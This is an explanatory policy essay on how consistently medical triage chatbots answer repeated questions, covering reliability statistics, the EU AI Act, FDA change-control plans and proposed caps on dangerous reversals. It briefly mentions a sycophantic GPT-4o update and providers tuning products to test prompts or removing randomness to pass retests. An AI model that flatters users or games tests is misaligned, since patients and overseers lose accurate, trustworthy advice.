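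Psychologists ask more of a test when it decides something about one person. The textbook *Psychometric Theory*, by Jum Nunnally, accepts a reliability of about 0.70 in early research, but sets 0.90 as the minimum for important decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable level. Random errors largely cancel out in a group's average, but a single person's score has no such protection. The typical error in one score is

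standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Intelligence tests commonly have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a reliability of 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 7.5 points, and 95% of people who take the test twice will get two scores that differ by no more than about 21 points. That difference shrinks to about 13 points with a reliability of 0.90 and about 9 with 0.95.

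In medical measurement, this range is called the repeatability coefficient. It has the same units as the measurement, so a doctor can compare it directly with the size of change that would alter treatment.

A standard can also set a separate limit for dangerous errors. ISO 15197:2013, the international standard for home blood-glucose meters, requires 95% of readings to fall within 15% of a laboratory value, or within 15 mg/dL at low concentrations. It also requires 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts errors by their likely effect on the patient. This is an accuracy standard, but a meter with erratic readings could not meet it.

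The US Food and Drug Administration considers test-retest reliability when a company uses a patient questionnaire to support claims about a medical product. Its 2009 guidance lists the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) and the time between tests as key considerations, but does not recommend a way to calculate the ICC, as Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*. A company can therefore choose between formulas that give quite different results for the same data.

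### What carries over to chatbots

Three of these practices suit chatbots well. A patient usually acts on a single answer, so the reliability requirement should be as strict as it is for tests used to make decisions about individuals. The product should have to meet that requirement even at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. Dangerous errors should have their own limit, as they do for glucose meters.

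A minimum ICC does not suit chatbots. Suppose clinicians test a triage assistant twice on the same 100 questions, 20 at each of five levels of urgency. In the second round, 99 recommendations stay the same and one changes from "call an ambulance" to "manage at home". The ICC is 0.96, above Nunnally's desirable level. With two such reversals it is still 0.92. Whoever runs the test can also raise the ICC by choosing questions that differ more in urgency.

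Koo and Li's advice to use at least 30 varied subjects and three raters also does not suit high-stakes chatbots. A chatbot that answers 30 questions twice without a dangerous reversal could still reverse itself dangerously on up to 9.5% of questions, at 95% confidence.

A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so a reliability requirement has to specify how long a test result stays valid and which changes invalidate it. Instruments usually don't change this way. A glucose meter, for example, keeps its design after it leaves the factory, so a test of some units is good evidence about the others.

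### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must include the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Requiring consistent accuracy is less strict than requiring consistent answers. In Xiao and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5.5's share of acceptable answers barely changed between rounds, although its advice on some questions did. A provider could argue that such a product performs consistently. That argument is harder to make under another paragraph of Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

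Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the required level to the system's purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If every chatbot on the market contradicts itself, that test gives a regulator little basis for requiring consistency. A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, may supply more detail, but it was still under development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its guide to robustness.

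Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime after it goes on sale, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the requirements. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that standards and national authorities arrived late. The regulation also makes the monitoring template voluntary, so that providers can fit their plans to their own organisation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act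 will take full effect in 2028.

High-risk systems lawfully on the market before a cut-off date are also exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The regulation's recital on this exemption does not specify whether putting a new model behind the same product would count as a significant change. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to postpone a real improvement or call it minor.

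The hospital's assistant would probably be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this category includes chatbots that sort people in a mental health crisis by urgency and chatbots that trigger emergency medical services in medical institutions, but not software that schedules appointments. Having a nurse check the answers would not by itself take a system out of the category.

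In both chatbot examples, the system is assumed to make no clinical assessment. A chatbot that does assess symptoms may be a medical device. If it needs outside certification as one, the later date applies, so an assistant with a more clinical task could have eight more months to comply. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law already protects people equally well. The AI Act's own requirements, possibly including those in Article 15, may then be limited for those products.

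General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the category depends on the provider's intended use. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, is treated as intending those uses too. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes it. On this reading, ChatGPT or Claude could itself be a high-risk system.

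The law firm DLA Piper (2026) places more of the responsibility on users, arguing that they determine the specific use and may take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, an organisation can also become a provider by giving a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. A hospital that turns a general model into a triage assistant should expect this to apply. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

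Some EU rules already cover ordinary chatbots, but they do not limit how often a chatbot may contradict itself. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies that make general-purpose models must document them, and those with the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. At the end of August, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face closer legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

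### American rules

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It normally does not regulate a general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not offer it for those purposes, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. It could regulate an assistant that a company sells to hospitals for sorting patients by urgency. The exemption in US law for software that supports clinical decisions covers tools for health professionals but not for patients.

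The FDA can let manufacturers update AI medical devices without a new application each time. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024.

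Such a plan works best when the manufacturer controls the model. A company that builds a triage device on another company's chatbot can plan to move from one snapshot to the next, but not for a fault on the provider's servers or an undisclosed change to a filter.

The FDA has done less to settle how companies should measure a device's performance once patients are using it. In September 2025 it requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duty.

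NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations monitor how an AI system behaves in production and plan for incidents and changes. It applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as other AI systems. A newer NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), covers the statistics of evaluating AI but does not specify what level of consistency a hospital should demand.

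### Three triggers for disclosure

Both the AI Act and the FDA's approach depend on knowing when a product has changed enough to matter. Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" are too vague for this. The Commission has offered an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training of a model, and rewriting a system prompt involves no training. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

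| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation, and possibly reconsider the product's legal classification |
| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold under the same model name | Update the documentation |
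| Component change | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

*Any numerical thresholds would be illustrative, according to Abraham and Bucknall.*

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has edited a prompt. It would have covered two of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026, the lower reasoning effort and the word limits. It would have been less useful during Anthropic's server faults of 2025, because the company did not know about them at first and only a drift test could have exposed them.

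The other two triggers depend on what the tests include. A rule based on refusals and standard benchmarks might have let through the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Abraham and Bucknall concede several weaknesses in their scheme. Somebody has to decide which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, and they do not try to settle either question. Providers could tune their products to the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts changed. Rotating the prompts, or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The scheme also fits open-weight models poorly because anyone can modify them after release.

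A duty to disclose is also hard to enforce if companies can forbid outsiders from testing their products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

The scheme also fails to protect patients from a chatbot that has always been inconsistent. All three triggers respond to change, so whatever their thresholds, they would never flag a chatbot that has sent one in five breathless patients home since its first day and the other four to hospital. Rules about updates therefore need to be combined with a limit on how inconsistent the product can be even when it hasn't changed.

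### An average or a cap

A regulator or hospital can require a minimum average agreement between a chatbot's repeated answers, for instance that 95% of them recommend the same action. Or it can cap the rate of dangerous reversals, in which one answer recommends emergency care and another recommends that the same patient stay home or book a routine appointment.

Average agreement is a practical measure. Ordinary disagreements are common enough that a few hundred questions give a fairly precise figure, and no one has to decide which disagreements are dangerous.

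A minimum agreement rate can favour the more dangerous product. Suppose one assistant gives the same recommendation 99% of the time but switches between "hospital" and "home" in the other 1%. Another gives the same recommendation only 90% of the time, but its disagreements are all between seeing a doctor today and seeing one tomorrow. A 95% minimum would admit the first assistant and reject the second.

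Even a 1% rate of dangerous reversals would affect many patients. If a million consultations were each repeated once, 10,000 would end in such a reversal. At most one answer in each reversed pair can be right, so at least 10,000 of the two million answers would be wrong. That is at least 5,000 wrong answers for every million patients who ask once. Most patients ask only once, so they would never see the contradiction.

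The cap should therefore be the main requirement, with average agreement as a supporting measure. Chishti and colleagues set separate limits for software for the same reason.

A cap on dangerous errors would go further still, because every reversal contains at least one error. If no more than 0.5% of single answers are dangerously wrong, no more than 1% of pairs can be dangerous reversals. A separate test for reversals is still useful because it needs no answer key. Clinicians have to write the right answer to a question before anyone can score accuracy, but a program can find reversals by asking the question twice and comparing the recommended levels of care. The hospital can do this with thousands of real enquiries, after removing names, and ask clinicians to read only the pairs that conflict.

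### A proposal by level of risk

No regulator has adopted the requirements proposed below. The percentages are judgements about acceptable risk, because no study has yet linked reversal rates to amounts of harm.

| Level | Example | Limit on dangerous reversals | Smallest test that could show it | After a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Drafting a letter to a doctor | None | None | The provider publishes a dated note |
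| Medium | Listing possible drug interactions for a pharmacist who checks each one | 1% | 299 pairs without a reversal | Repeat the test within a week |
| High | Telling patients how urgently they need care | 0.1% | 2,995 pairs without a reversal | Repeat the test before release, and monitor daily |

*The limits apply to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Each pair is two answers to a different question.*

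At the high level, the limit on reversals should apply separately to emergencies. If emergencies make up 5% of enquiries and all the reversals occur among them, an overall limit of 0.1% would allow reversals in 2% of emergencies. Every level with a limit also needs minimum standards of accuracy, including a limit on needless trips to hospital, because otherwise an assistant could pass by sending everyone there.

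A test that permits no reversals will reject some good products by chance. A product with a true reversal rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the medium limit, has a 26% chance of at least one reversal in 299 pairs. The tester can instead ask 473 questions twice and permit one reversal. This gives the same protection against a product whose true rate is 1%, and the 0.1% product passes 92% of the time.

Even the high-level test is affordable. Grading its 5,990 answers automatically would cost about $9 at the price in Li's study of graders. Finding nearly 3,000 different emergency questions would be harder. A single hospital might not have enough, so several would have to pool theirs.

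Today's chatbots would probably not meet these limits without extra safeguards. Xiao and colleagues tested three chatbots, and for the most consistent, ChatGPT-5.5, the upper end of the confidence interval for major triage inconsistencies was 4.7%. Their definition is slightly broader than the one used here, but 4.7% is far above both limits.

A hospital could reduce reversals by running each patient's question through the model three times and showing the patient the most urgent answer. If the model recommends hospital 80% of the time for some emergency, two single answers conflict 32% of the time. With the most urgent of three, the patient is told to stay at home only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and two such results conflict 1.6% of the time. However, this method sends more people with mild complaints to hospital unnecessarily. If a single answer does so 5% of the time, the most urgent of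 three does so 14% of the time. The method also doesn't help with an emergency that the model gets wrong every time.

### Objections to strict requirements

A requirement for consistency could entrench errors. In Huang and colleagues' prescription study, ChatGPT had a high ICC although it missed most of the problems. A company under pressure to pass a repeat test might also remove the randomness from its product, which would hide near-ties between "hospital" and "home". Any rule that checks only repeated answers has these weaknesses. The accuracy standards address part of the problem, and rewording each question the second time can address the rest, because near-ties are then more likely to show up as contradictions.

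A hospital that must retest every version may stay on an old one and miss safety fixes. Some faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, need repair within hours. One solution is to follow the FDA's change control plans, which settle in advance which changes a company may make and how it must test them. A hospital could similarly agree with its supplier that an urgent safety fix goes live at once and the repeat test follows within a day. Ordinary improvements can wait for the test. Staying on an old version is only a temporary option, because providers retire their snapshots.

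Clinicians also contradict themselves. Wuerz, Fernandes and Alarcon (1998), in *Inconsistency of emergency department triage*, asked triage staff to rate the urgency of the same five written cases on two occasions. Only about a quarter of them gave all five cases the same rating both times. If every rating was equally likely to stay the same, each had about a 75% chance of doing so. This suggests that it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a chatbot, but the figure can't be compared with a chatbot's rate of major inconsistencies, because the study is old and counted any change of rating.

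The comparison with clinicians also has limits. A nurse can look at the patient, ask another question and notice that the patient cannot finish a sentence. Different nurses make different mistakes on different days, whereas an update to a chatbot can change the advice to every patient at once. The fairest test would be to give the same cases twice to the chatbot and to the nurses it would replace or assist, and score both by the same rule. If the nurses' rate of dangerous reversals were 0.5%, a limit of 0.1% for the chatbot would be hard to defend.

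The hardest objection to strict limits is that they could deny help to people who have no nurse to call. Suppose 1,000 of these people have an emergency, and 700 would go to hospital on their own judgement. An assistant with a 97% chance of telling each person to go would send 970. If everyone followed its advice, 270 more people would get care. But the assistant would contradict itself on 5.8% of repeated questions, far above the proposed limits, so a strict rule would keep it off the market.

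How often this happens depends on things nobody has measured well, such as how people describe their symptoms and whether they follow the advice. Where the alternative is no care, a health authority could reasonably accept a higher reversal rate for a limited time. It should not waive the testing or the duty to publish the result, because people without a doctor are the least able to get a second opinion when a chatbot tells them to stay at home.
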